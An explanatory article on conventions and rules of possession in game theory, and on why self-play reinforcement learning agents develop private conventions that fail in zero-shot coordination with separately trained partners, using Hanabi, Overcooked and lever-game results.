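# Self-play conventions, zero-shot coordination and rules of possession among AI agents

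## What is a convention, and why is respect for possession one?

Zero-shot coordination is cooperation between separately trained artificial agents at their first meeting. It is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Developers commonly let such agents practise with copies of themselves, and the agents often settle on habits that work well within the group but fail with outside partners. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long studied such habits, which they call conventions. A familiar example is the rule that whoever holds a thing keeps it. This rule is arbitrary in the simplest model of a contest over property, because the opposite rule works exactly as well.

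### Coordination problems and conventions

People face a coordination problem when they do better by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to dine together at one of two restaurants. Neither cares which, so each scores 1 if they pick the same place and 0 if they do not. Drivers on a two-lane road have the same problem with higher stakes, since the side they keep to hardly matters as long as they all keep to the same one.

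The standard analysis of how people solve such problems comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969). On his definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when the members have common knowledge that:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
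- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all the others, or all but one, conform;
- some incompatible regularity exists to which everyone would equally have preferred general conformity, had the others followed that one instead.

Driving on the right in the United States meets every condition. A driver there has good reason to keep right because the others do, and would have equally good reason to keep left if the others did. This last condition makes a convention arbitrary. Eating and sleeping are also regularities, but they aren't conventions because they have no workable alternative.

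Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis's critics have said that this is a lot to ask. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because a different history could have given them another that worked as well. Burge's version suits artificial agents better than Lewis's does, since an agent may follow a rule without any record of the rules it might have learned instead. For such agents, it is enough to define a convention as a self-sustaining regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem which another regularity could have solved as well. The economist Young (1996), in *The Economics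 of Convention*, similarly describes conventions as "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

People who have no convention yet and cannot talk can still pick the same option if one stands out, even when the payoffs do not single it out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York City on a given day, with no way of arranging it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, although any other place and time would have worked if both had chosen it. Lewis built on this idea, arguing that a first success, even a lucky one, makes the same choice stand out the next time, and that precedent gradually turns it into a convention.

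The philosopher Margaret Gilbert pointed out that a focal point's prominence gives nobody a reason to choose it unless they expect the others to choose it too. Prominence also depends on a shared background, so a visitor who has never heard of Grand Central Station will not think of going there.

### The Hawk-Dove game

Property is harder than driving, because two parties who want the same thing disagree about who should have it. Biologists model the conflict with the Hawk-Dove game. Two contestants meet over a prize worth $V$ to each of them. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, and an injury costs $C$. A Dove makes a show of interest and retreats if the other fights. The payoffs to the contestant named on the left are these:

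| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| Dove | $0$ | $V/2$ |

Two Hawks are evenly matched, so each is equally likely to win $V$ or lose $C$. Two Doves settle the matter without harm, and each has an even chance of the prize. The interesting case is when $C$ exceeds $V$, so that losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth.

In a population of Doves, a lone Hawk takes $V$ at every meeting while the others average $V/2$. In a population of Hawks, a lone Dove gets nothing, which still beats the negative payoff of constant fighting. So neither way of playing can last on its own. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, worked out what can. Their test is the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy such that once a whole population follows it, a rare mutant with a different strategy cannot do better. Write $E(A,B)$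 for the payoff to $A$ against $B$. Then strategy $I$ is stable if, for every alternative $J$,

$$E(I,I) > E(J,I), \quad \text{or} \quad E(I,I) = E(J,I) \ \text{and} \ E(I,J) > E(J,J).$$

When contestants have nothing on which to base their choice between Hawk and Dove, the stable strategy is a mixture of the two. If opponents play Hawk with probability $p$, a Hawk expects $p(V-C)/2 + (1-p)V$ and a Dove expects $(1-p)V/2$. These payoffs are equal when $p = V/C$. If the prize is worth $V = 4$ and an injury subtracts $C = 12$, contestants play Hawk a third of the time, one meeting in nine is a fight, and each contestant averages 4/3. Two Doves would average 2, so having no rule loses each contestant an average of 2/3 per meeting.

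All of this requires $C$ to be larger than $V$. If the prize were worth more than the injury, fighting would be the better choice whatever the opponent did, and no rule about who should yield could hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's table for this game doesn't meet this condition. It has a prize of 2 and, in effect, an injury cost of 1, so a contestant does better to fight even an opponent who is certain to fight back.

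### Adding a possession cue

Suppose one contestant is already in possession when the other arrives, and both can see this. The fact that marks one as the holder and the other as the newcomer is a possession cue. Suppose also that it changes neither the value of the prize nor the odds in a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. They concede that any real difference is likely to have some effect, but they study the pure case to find out whether a difference that has none could still settle a contest.

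Possession could settle a contest in two ways. Under the Bourgeois strategy, a contestant fights when it is the holder and yields when it is the newcomer. Under the paradoxical strategy, it does the reverse. These names follow *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018). Maynard Smith and Parker describe both strategies but reserve the word "paradoxical" for contests won by the weaker party or the one with less to gain.

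We can check that the Bourgeois strategy is stable by placing a single contestant in a population that follows it, assuming the contestant is the holder in half of its meetings. The numbers in brackets are again for $V = 4$ and $C = 12$.

| Strategy of the single contestant | As holder | As newcomer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | $V$ | $0$ | $V/2$ (2) |
| Always Dove | $V/2$ | $0$ | $V/4$ (1) |
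| Always Hawk | $V$ | $(V-C)/2$ | $(3V-C)/4$ (0) |
| Paradoxical | $V/2$ | $(V-C)/2$ | $(2V-C)/4$ (−1) |

A contestant cannot do better than follow the convention if its opponent follows it. Yielding to an opponent who will fight gives 0, while fighting back gives a loss. If the opponent will yield, fighting gives the whole prize and yielding gives half of it on average. A contestant therefore does best by doing the opposite of what its opponent will do, and any cue that both read the same way can settle who fights and who yields.

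By the same figures, with "holder" and "newcomer" swapped, a population of paradoxical players is just as stable, and a lone Bourgeois player does worst in it. The two strategies are also equally efficient. In either population, one contestant gets the whole prize at every meeting and nobody is hurt, so the average payoff is $V/2$, or 2 in the example, compared with 4/3 for contestants without a rule. Since either rule sustains itself and would have settled the contests equally well, the choice between them is a convention.

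Respect for possession doesn't quite fit Lewis's definition of a convention. A driver who keeps right wants everyone else to keep right, but a holder who fights for the prize would be happiest if everyone else always gave way. The economist Robert Sugden used rules of possession to argue that Lewis's definition is too narrow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fixing it amounts to dropping the requirement that people prefer general conformity. The rest of the definition is enough here, because the contestants disagree about who should win but both lose if they fail to agree on who yields.

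Some derivations of property from self-interest make possession look less arbitrary than this. In *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, Yee (2018) adds respect for possession to the Hawk-Dove game and finds that it is the only stable strategy when fighting does enough harm, no matter how rarely a contestant is the owner. But contestants in that model have only four options, which are to always fight, always yield, mix the two or respect possession. They can't follow the reverse rule, under which owners yield and challengers fight. Yee notes that a strategy's stability depends on which others it competes with. Whether it is the only stable strategy depends on this too. If the reverse rule is available, both it and respect for possession are stable.

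Real contests are seldom so evenly balanced, and a small difference between the contestants can favour one rule over the other. An owner that has built a nest, for example, has more to lose than an intruder has to gain. In Maynard Smith and Parker's analysis of unequal stakes, both rules can still be stable once established, but a population that starts out ignoring the difference can move only to the rule that favours the party with more to gain. For that reason they think the reverse rule is unlikely in nature, though they do not exclude it. The simple model also treats each meeting as a separate event. If the winner of one contest is the holder in the next, the prize changes hands every time in a paradoxical population, and any loss from moving it is a disadvantage of that rule.

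A population of learning agents need not come to respect possession. Foley and colleagues simulated agents that learned separately how to act as host and as visitor, by repeating actions that had been rewarded. When the agents visited one another at random and the payoffs were symmetric, the populations split evenly between the Bourgeois and the paradoxical rule. When the agents also learned whom to visit, the paradoxical rule became by far the most common outcome, and it remained common even where the payoffs moderately favoured the Bourgeois rule. Hosts that tended to yield attracted visitors, who learned to be aggressive. Foley and colleagues infer that the territorial behaviour of real animals is probably not mainly a matter of convention, though this inference depends on how accurately their model represents the way animals choose whom to meet.

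The best-known evidence that animals use the cue concerns the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon*, whose males occupy hilltops and wait there for females. A male who arrives at an occupied hilltop soon retreats. Larry Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on its day off. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging contest. Apparently each had come to count as the holder, so neither gave way. The experiment is only suggestive, because Maynard Smith and Parker heard about it from Gilbert in person, and Yee reports that he never published it after a virus killed his butterflies before he could finish. The model assumes that both parties agree on who the holder is, and the experiment illustrates that without this agreement they can follow the same rule and still fight.

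### From butterflies to trained agents

An artificial agent acts on a policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions from what it has observed. It acquires the policy in a training run, which is one complete training from a given random start. The number that fixes the randomness is called the seed, and people in the field often say "seed" to mean the run. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with partners that train alongside it, so all the partners it meets come from the same run and follow whatever convention emerges there.

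Another run may arrive at a different convention because of how self-play works. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give the example of self-driving vehicles from several firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic every day. Separately trained agents have no good way to choose the same side of the road. People in that position might fall back on a focal point. Hu and colleagues point out that agents cannot do this in the strict version of the problem, because focal points usually come from labels that mean something to everyone involved, and the agents share no such labels.

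To find out how far agents depend on private conventions, researchers use cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual measure for two-player games in which both players receive the same reward. Let $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ be the expected score when the agent from run $i$ takes the first seat and the agent from run $j$ takes the second. The cross-play score of the two runs averages over both seatings:

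$$XP(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2) + J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2) \right].$$

With $S$ runs, the average self-play score is the mean over runs paired with themselves, and the average cross-play score is the mean over all pairs of different runs:

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} XP(\pi_i, \pi_i), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} XP(\pi_i, \pi_j).$$

The gap $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$ measures reliance on private conventions. Suppose a driving game pays 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash, and that two of four runs learn to keep left and two learn to keep right. Each run always passes safely when paired with itself, so $\overline{SP}$ is 1. Each run matches only one of the other three, so $\overline{XP}$ is 1/3 and the gap is 2/3. A small gap is good only if the scores are also high, since agents that play badly with everyone, including themselves,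 have no gap either.

The same measure applies to the Hawk-Dove game if the score is the average of the two contestants' payoffs. A run that learns the Bourgeois rule and a run that learns the paradoxical rule both score $V/2$ in self-play. A developer who looked only at that score would see no fights and no difference between the runs. The mismatch would appear only when agents from the two runs played each other.

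Suppose several developers each train agents that will have to settle who gets what, and each developer's agents learn only among themselves. The agents might all learn to respect possession, in which case an agent could rely on that rule with any partner. Each developer's agents might instead agree with one another but clash with everyone else's. Or the rule might vary from one training run to the next, so that even two agents from the same developer could not count on sharing one.

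## Why does self-play settle on arbitrary conventions?

In self-play, one learning algorithm adjusts both partners so as to raise the score they earn together. If $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the expected score of a pair of policies, the algorithm looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

The self-play objective does not measure how well either agent would play with anyone outside the pair. When several joint policies tie for the highest score, accidents of training decide which one the pair learns.

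### How training breaks a tie

The smallest example has two levers. Two agents each pull one without seeing the other's choice, and they score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the first agent pulls the left lever with probability $p$ and the second does so with probability $q$. Then

$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 2p - 1.$$

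An algorithm that climbs this slope raises $p$ when $q$ is above one half and lowers it when $q$ is below. Neither probability would change if both were exactly one half, but agents start from random settings and learn from a noisy sample of games, so they don't stay balanced for long. If $q$ is 0.51, the slope for $p$ is only 0.02. As $p$ rises, it causes $q$ to rise too, and by the time $q$ reaches 0.9, the slope for $p$ is 0.8. Both agents end up always pulling the left-hand lever. If both had started slightly below one half, the same process would have led them to always pull the right-hand one.

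*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) similarly explains that, in general, one algorithm typically has many possible end points when its starting points are random or its estimates of the slope are noisy. Once the agents settle on a convention, they also stop encountering the alternatives in training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that the partners adapt to each other, and their own policies determine which situations they meet in training. Two agents that always pull left never meet a partner that pulls right, so they never learn how to deal with one.

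The standard illustration is the lever game of Hu and colleagues. In the first version, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score 1 if they choose the same one. Without prior contact they can only guess, so they match a tenth of the time. In the second version, one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1. A self-play pair still learns to pull one of the nine levers worth 1, and it scores 1 every time. Two agents from separate runs score 1 if their runs happened to pick the same lever and 0 otherwise. If every run is equally likely to pick any of the nine, these agents score 1/9 on average, or about 0.11.

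The lever worth 0.9 is the only one that differs from all the others, so two strangers could both find it. But self-play moves agents towards the other levers from the start. With a partner that still pulls all ten levers equally often, a lever worth 1 yields 0.1 on average, while the lever worth 0.9 yields 0.09. Hu and colleagues trained 30 runs of this game, and the self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-play, the training method they propose instead, leads agents to the 0.9 lever.

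What makes the nine levers hard to choose between is a symmetry, a relabelling of actions, observations or roles that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Hu and colleagues also give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the middle, where swapping "up" and "down" throughout changes nothing that matters. Let $\phi$ be such a relabelling and $\phi(\pi)$ the policy that results from applying it to $\pi$. Relabelling both partners in the same way leaves their score as it was:

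$$J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

So for every optimal pair that relies on one way of telling symmetric options apart, there is always another equally optimal pair that relies on a different way. The equation doesn't cover $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$, the score when only one partner is relabelled, which is the score two agents get when one comes from each pair. In the lever game, that score can drop from 1 to 0.

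Mismatched conventions can also cause accidents, which are worse than a missed reward. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. In some training runs self-play would teach the pair to swerve left, and in others right, so robots from separate runs would crash in half of their meetings. Slowing down would be safer with a stranger, but robots that have trained together don't need to.

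Forkel and colleagues put numbers on a similar choice. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time and both receive the payoff in the matching cell, with one agent's action giving the row and the other's the column:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

A pair gets its highest score, 2, when both agents take the first action or both take the second. If half of all runs learn the first and half the second, agents paired across runs score 2 or −2 equally often, for an average of 0. Agents that always took the third action would score 1 with everyone. If the partner takes the first action with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the first action scores higher on average than the third only when $p > 3q$. This holds for a partner from the same run, which always takes the first action, but not for a stranger who is equally likely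 to take the first or the second.

All these averages assume that runs spread evenly over the available conventions, which may not be true. *PopGen* (2026) included a task in which agents meet at one of four landmarks. There were five experiments, each with four self-play runs trained from different seeds. The four runs favoured four different landmarks in only one experiment, and in another they all settled on the western one. These counts are weak evidence for *PopGen*'s interpretation that runs collapse onto a few conventions. Four runs choosing at random would cover all four landmarks only about 9% of the time, so one experiment in five is no fewer than expected by chance. They would all agree in one experiment out of 64, so the probability of seeing this at least once in five experiments is about 8%, which is low but not remarkable.

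The same source reports a clearer pattern in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup together. Self-play pairs mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or scooped out the soup. When different runs favor the same behavior, their agents will match at a higher rate than the even-spread figure. This comes from a shared bias in the training method or the task, and agents trained with a different method might not have it.

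### Why chess escapes and Hanabi does not

Programs trained only by self-play have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Separate training runs may find different optimal policies, but that doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Let $v$ be the first player's expected result when both sides play optimally. An optimal policy for the first player secures at least $v$ whatever the second player does, and an optimal policy for the second player holds the first to at most $v$ whatever the first player does. So if the two players' policies come from different runs and both are optimal, the expected result is still $v$. Treutlein and colleagues credit this interchangeability of optimal policies to John Nash and note that it holds against optimal opponents. Against a weak opponent, one optimal policy may win by more than another, though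 none can do worse than $v$. Trained programs only approximate optimal play, so for them the guarantee is also approximate.

In the lever game, "always pull the third lever" is half of an optimal pair, but it guarantees nothing on its own, because a partner that always pulls the fourth reduces the score to 0. Rivals can have the same problem. In the Hawk-Dove contest, the Bourgeois and paradoxical rules each prevent fights within their own population, but two contestants who follow different rules fight in half of their meetings. The contest is not zero-sum, since a fight harms both sides on average, and stable strategies from different populations are not interchangeable.

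Hidden information makes the problem worse. The usual formal model for cooperative tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which all the agents share one reward but each observes only part of the situation. When an agent sees something that its partner cannot, its actions can convey that information, and what an action means depends on the agent's policy.

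In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build a stack of cards in the right order for each of five colours, with a top score of 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are limited, and playing a card out of order loses one of three lives. Players therefore benefit from packing extra meaning into each hint, and partners who train together can settle on any code. Hu and colleagues describe a self-play agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

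The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of hints. If a pair uses the five colour hints in Hanabi to stand for five different moves, there are 120 ways to assign the moves to the colours. No assignment is better than another, because the colours are interchangeable under the rules. Two pairs that chose their codes at random would agree on the meaning of one hint in five on average. A mismatch with the levers affects a single choice, but a misread hint in Hanabi leads to a wrong belief about the cards, and later moves build on that belief. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) credits Hanabi with revealing the problem with private conventions, because policies that scored well together failed with partners trained separately.

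### The zero-shot coordination problem

Hu and colleagues ask what learning rule designers should all agree to use when they work independently and cannot coordinate their agents' policies beforehand. Their agents will have to cooperate in tasks that nobody can specify in advance, as vehicles from different firms must in traffic.

Designers can agree on a learning rule but not on a list of conventions, such as keeping left, because they don't know which tasks their agents will face. They also lack common labels, so "pull the third lever" would mean nothing to them. In the resulting test, as Treutlein and colleagues describe it, each designer uses the agreed rule to train a full team and keeps one member. The kept members then play a single game together.

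Zero-shot coordination is close to ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins partners whose behaviour is unknown and adapts to them during the interaction. An ad hoc agent has to work with whatever partners it meets, and these may be ordinary self-play agents. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the lever game, an ad hoc agent with such partners can do no better than pick at random from the nine levers with a reward of 1. Choosing the 0.9 lever would get it nothing, because none of its partners would pull it. In zero-shot coordination, every partner's designer has also prepared for strangers, so the 0.9 lever becomes worth choosing. This makes the learning rule itself something like a convention, since a designer benefits from following it only if the others do.

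Even a good rule cannot ensure coordination in every game. In the first version of the lever game, all ten levers give a reward of 1, so agents using a rule that ignores labels cannot expect to match more than one time in ten. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the general point that removing arbitrary conventions does not settle what agents should coordinate on when their options remain symmetric.

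Treutlein and colleagues argue that ruling out common labels is not enough, because designers who may agree on every detail of an algorithm could still build in the kind of arbitrary choice that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. They propose that designers may share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and they leave a precise version to later work. Their version is probably more realistic for commercial developers, since rival firms are more likely to know one another's general methods than one another's code.

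### Older forms of the problem

Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by deviating alone. Every matched pair of levers is a Nash equilibrium, including the pair that earns only 0.9. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) recounts Nash's argument that a theory of rational play should make a single prediction, and that players who know the prediction should have no reason to depart from it. Such a prediction has to be an equilibrium, and van Damme asks how it can be unique when the game has several equilibria.

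*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1988) gives rational criteria for selecting one equilibrium in any noncooperative game, where no outside party can enforce agreements. Treutlein and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as the case where the equilibria to choose among are optimal policies for a team with a shared reward. In other cases, players can also prefer different equilibria, as the holder of a resource and a newcomer do.

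Harsanyi and Selten require that the solution not depend on how anyone labels the game. The same idea rules out "the third lever", but Treutlein and colleagues show that it can rule out too much. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers in each of two rounds, scoring 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's choice after the first round. A sensible plan is to guess in the first round and repeat the choice if it matched. If it didn't, each player picks at random between the two levers they pulled. This plan averages −0.7 over the two rounds. When Treutlein and colleagues translated the game into Harsanyi and Selten's format, the second round's levers could be relabelled separately from the first's. "The same lever as before" then no longer identified a lever, so the solution was to guess in both rounds, which averages −1.6. The comparison is informal and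 depends on the translation. Treutlein and colleagues also note that Harsanyi and Selten's solution would be infeasible to compute for large games.

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies repeated play between players who want the same outcome but cannot tell how a partner will choose among several equilibria. The players use early rounds to create a precedent and then treat it as a focal point. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains the restriction that Crawford and Haller put on players without common labels. Such players must treat actions alike until play distinguishes them, and players in the same position must follow the same strategy.

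With three actions, this restriction leaves exactly one best plan. Each player chooses at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat their choices. If they don't, each switches to the action that neither chose. They therefore always match from the second round onwards, although neither has a name for the action they will share.

With two actions, there is no single best plan. The players can randomise until they match, then either repeat their choices for ever or switch back and forth together. Both plans keep them matched, so both are optimal, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose the match. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players need a higher-level convention for choosing between the plans. They find a unique best plan only with three actions, or with five if the players care little about later rounds. In the experiments in *An Experimental Investigation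 of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, some people learned optimally when the task was simple and they had little information, but others did not use the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

Repeating what worked seems natural to most people because they have seen it done many times before. Agents that learn only from their own partners lack that experience, so one training run could learn to repeat after a match and another to switch, and both would score equally well in self-play.

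## How badly do self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners?

In the best-known test, self-play agents lost about 90% of their score when they played with agents from other training runs. The loss varies widely with the training method and the task, and part of it can have causes other than conventions.

### Scores in Hanabi

Most of the measurements come from Hanabi, where players rely on hints about their own cards and can score at most 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test of how well agents score with a familiar partner and how well they join a team of strangers. The paper pointed out that a high self-play score is of little use if teammates have to follow the policy exactly. In its test with strangers, an agent sees ten recorded games of its new teammates and then plays one game with them. The tester repeats this at least 1,000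 times for each team and clears the agent's memory after every game. Because the agent can study its teammates first, the test is closer to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination.

Hu and colleagues ran the stricter test, with no recorded games to study. They trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi self-play, using three seeds for each of four slightly different neural network designs. These agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with one another. The two agents that disagreed about whether a colour hint meant "discard" or "play" came from this group.

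Hu and colleagues then trained twelve more SAD agents that also had to predict, during training, whether a card was playable, discardable or still unknown. This auxiliary task barely changed the self-play score but raised the cross-play score to 17.65.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | 3.02 |
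| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 | 21.09 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the prediction task pushes agents to act on what the hints and visible cards establish, which is the same in every run. The size of the failure depends heavily on the training method. A developer who compared only self-play scores would have seen a difference of 0.12 points between the two groups.

The last column shows how uneven the failure can be. Leaving out a single agent raises the second group's cross-play average from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. The other agents typically did well with ten of their eleven possible partners and failed almost completely with that one.

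The mixture of network designs may also have made the scores worse. Another self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues took from an earlier project, scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. The second score overstates how well such agents usually do, because they chose this one for its cross-play results. The same agent averaged only 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, so its good score across seeds did not carry over to people.

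### Partners that imitate people

Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial stand-ins for human players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the public website hanab.live. They first trained agents to copy human moves. These copies failed in positions they had not seen, and the two-player versions scored zero in 11% to 18% of their games. The researchers then improved them with self-play while penalising drift from the copied policy. The finished two-player stand-ins averaged 22.76 with their own partners and almost never scored zero. They still predicted the next move correctly 63% of the time in human games they had not seen in training.

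An ordinary self-play agent averaged 10.16 over 1,000 two-player games with these stand-ins, with a median of 14. The mean is lower because a team that makes three mistakes scores zero in this test, however many cards it has already played. With three players, the self-play agent averaged 6.34 with a median of zero, while the stand-ins averaged 20.86 among themselves. Hu and colleagues' figure of 9.15 from the board game club trial was scored more leniently, because players kept their points after a third mistake.

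The self-play baseline came from a single seed, and another seed might have done better or worse. The stand-ins were trained only on games that follow the H-Group conventions, a system that the hanab.live community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that players mix its techniques freely enough to give a variety of styles, but people who have never learned the system may play quite differently. The team has not yet tested the stand-ins with live human partners, which it calls the ultimate validation.

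DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, was tested without any Hanabi training. In two-player games, it averaged 5.43 when its prompt described only the current position and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the H-Group conventions its partner used. Even with the explanation, it scored zero in at least half of its games. With three players, the explanation made almost no difference (14.38 without it and 14.62 with it). These results rest on 100 games per condition and an old model, so they are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

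### Private conventions or unfamiliar situations?

The cooking game Overcooked became the other common test. Carroll and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), where they showed that self-play agents fail at it with human partners. They also put trained agents online for people to play with. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues tried these agents in *OvercookedV2* (2025) and found that the agents could fail even in the simplest kitchen. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

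The agent had probably never seen plates arranged that way in training. A clash of conventions is an unlikely explanation for its behaviour, since it could still have carried out every step of the recipe. An agent can fail with a stranger because they follow incompatible conventions, or because the stranger creates situations the agent has not practised.

Gessler and colleagues separate the two causes with a guessing game. One player sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of a row of numbered bulbs. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button the player presses. The partner sees the bulb and guesses the animal, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. The players don't need to agree on a button, because the partner can work out the animal from any bulb. Yet when ten pairs were trained by self-play, the agents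 guessed well with their own partners and badly with the others. Each had learned to read only the bulbs that its own partner usually lit. An agent that trained with a partner pressing buttons at random had seen every bulb, and it scored perfectly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the failure in Overcooked has this cause by training ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten with a wider range of starting positions. They recorded games between every pairing of the second ten and saved every tenth position. Each of these agents then continued in self-play, starting its games from randomly chosen saved positions. The researchers repeated this procedure ten times during training. No agent trained with one from another run, so agents from different runs had no chance to practise a common convention.

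In two of the five original kitchens, ordinary self-play agents did equally well with strangers. The table gives average scores for the other three, then for several kitchens from OvercookedV2, a new version of the game that Gessler and colleagues designed as a harder test of coordination.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: other runs | Added positions: own partner | Added positions: other runs |
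|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring (original) | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination (original) | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit (original) | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple (new) | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring (new) | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test Time Simple (new) | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test Time Wide (new) | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
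| Demo Cook Simple (new) | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in the original game come largely from unfamiliar situations, which makes it unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The results for Forced Coordination support this well, since the added positions reduced the gap from 61 to 8. The evidence is weaker in Counter Circuit, where the gap fell from 104 to 44, and weaker still in Coordination Ring, where it fell from 118 to 71. Cross-play scores more than doubled in both of these kitchens, so unfamiliar situations clearly mattered. But Gessler and colleagues also suggest that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, and private conventions would be expected when agents must choose between such strategies.

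The added positions are more useful for diagnosing the failure than for fixing it. Collecting them requires recording games between the separately trained agents, which independent developers may be unable to do before their agents first play together.

In the new kitchens, each cook sees only the nearby squares, and the required recipe varies. Often only one cook can see the recipe and has to pass it on to the other. Self-play pairs invent signals for this, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter, and a stranger who doesn't know the signal may stand still or keep delivering the wrong dish. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can fall below zero.

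Extra starting positions helped much less here. In Grounded Coordination Ring and Test Time Simple, the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners did not shrink. It shrank in Test Time Wide, but mostly because the agents became worse with their own partners. The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where a cook can reveal the recipe by putting the first ingredients into the pot. Cross-play scores there rose from 36 to 112, so even a kitchen designed to test communication can partly test whether agents have seen enough situations.

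*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in Hanabi as a test. Recent methods achieve nearly perfect cross-play between seeds, which leaves little room to measure further progress. The 2.52 for SAD therefore shows how one self-play method performed in 2020, and better training can avoid most of that loss. Ruhdorfer and colleagues propose Yōkai, another cooperative card game, as a new test. An earlier workshop paper by Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025) explains that agents take turns peeking at hidden cards and moving them. To play well, an agent must track what its partner knows about cards that may since have moved.

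### The convention gap

A drop in score with a new partner does not show which convention the old partners shared, or whether they shared one. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure of conventions in Hanabi. For each card played, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see, and then compare these predictions with what happened.

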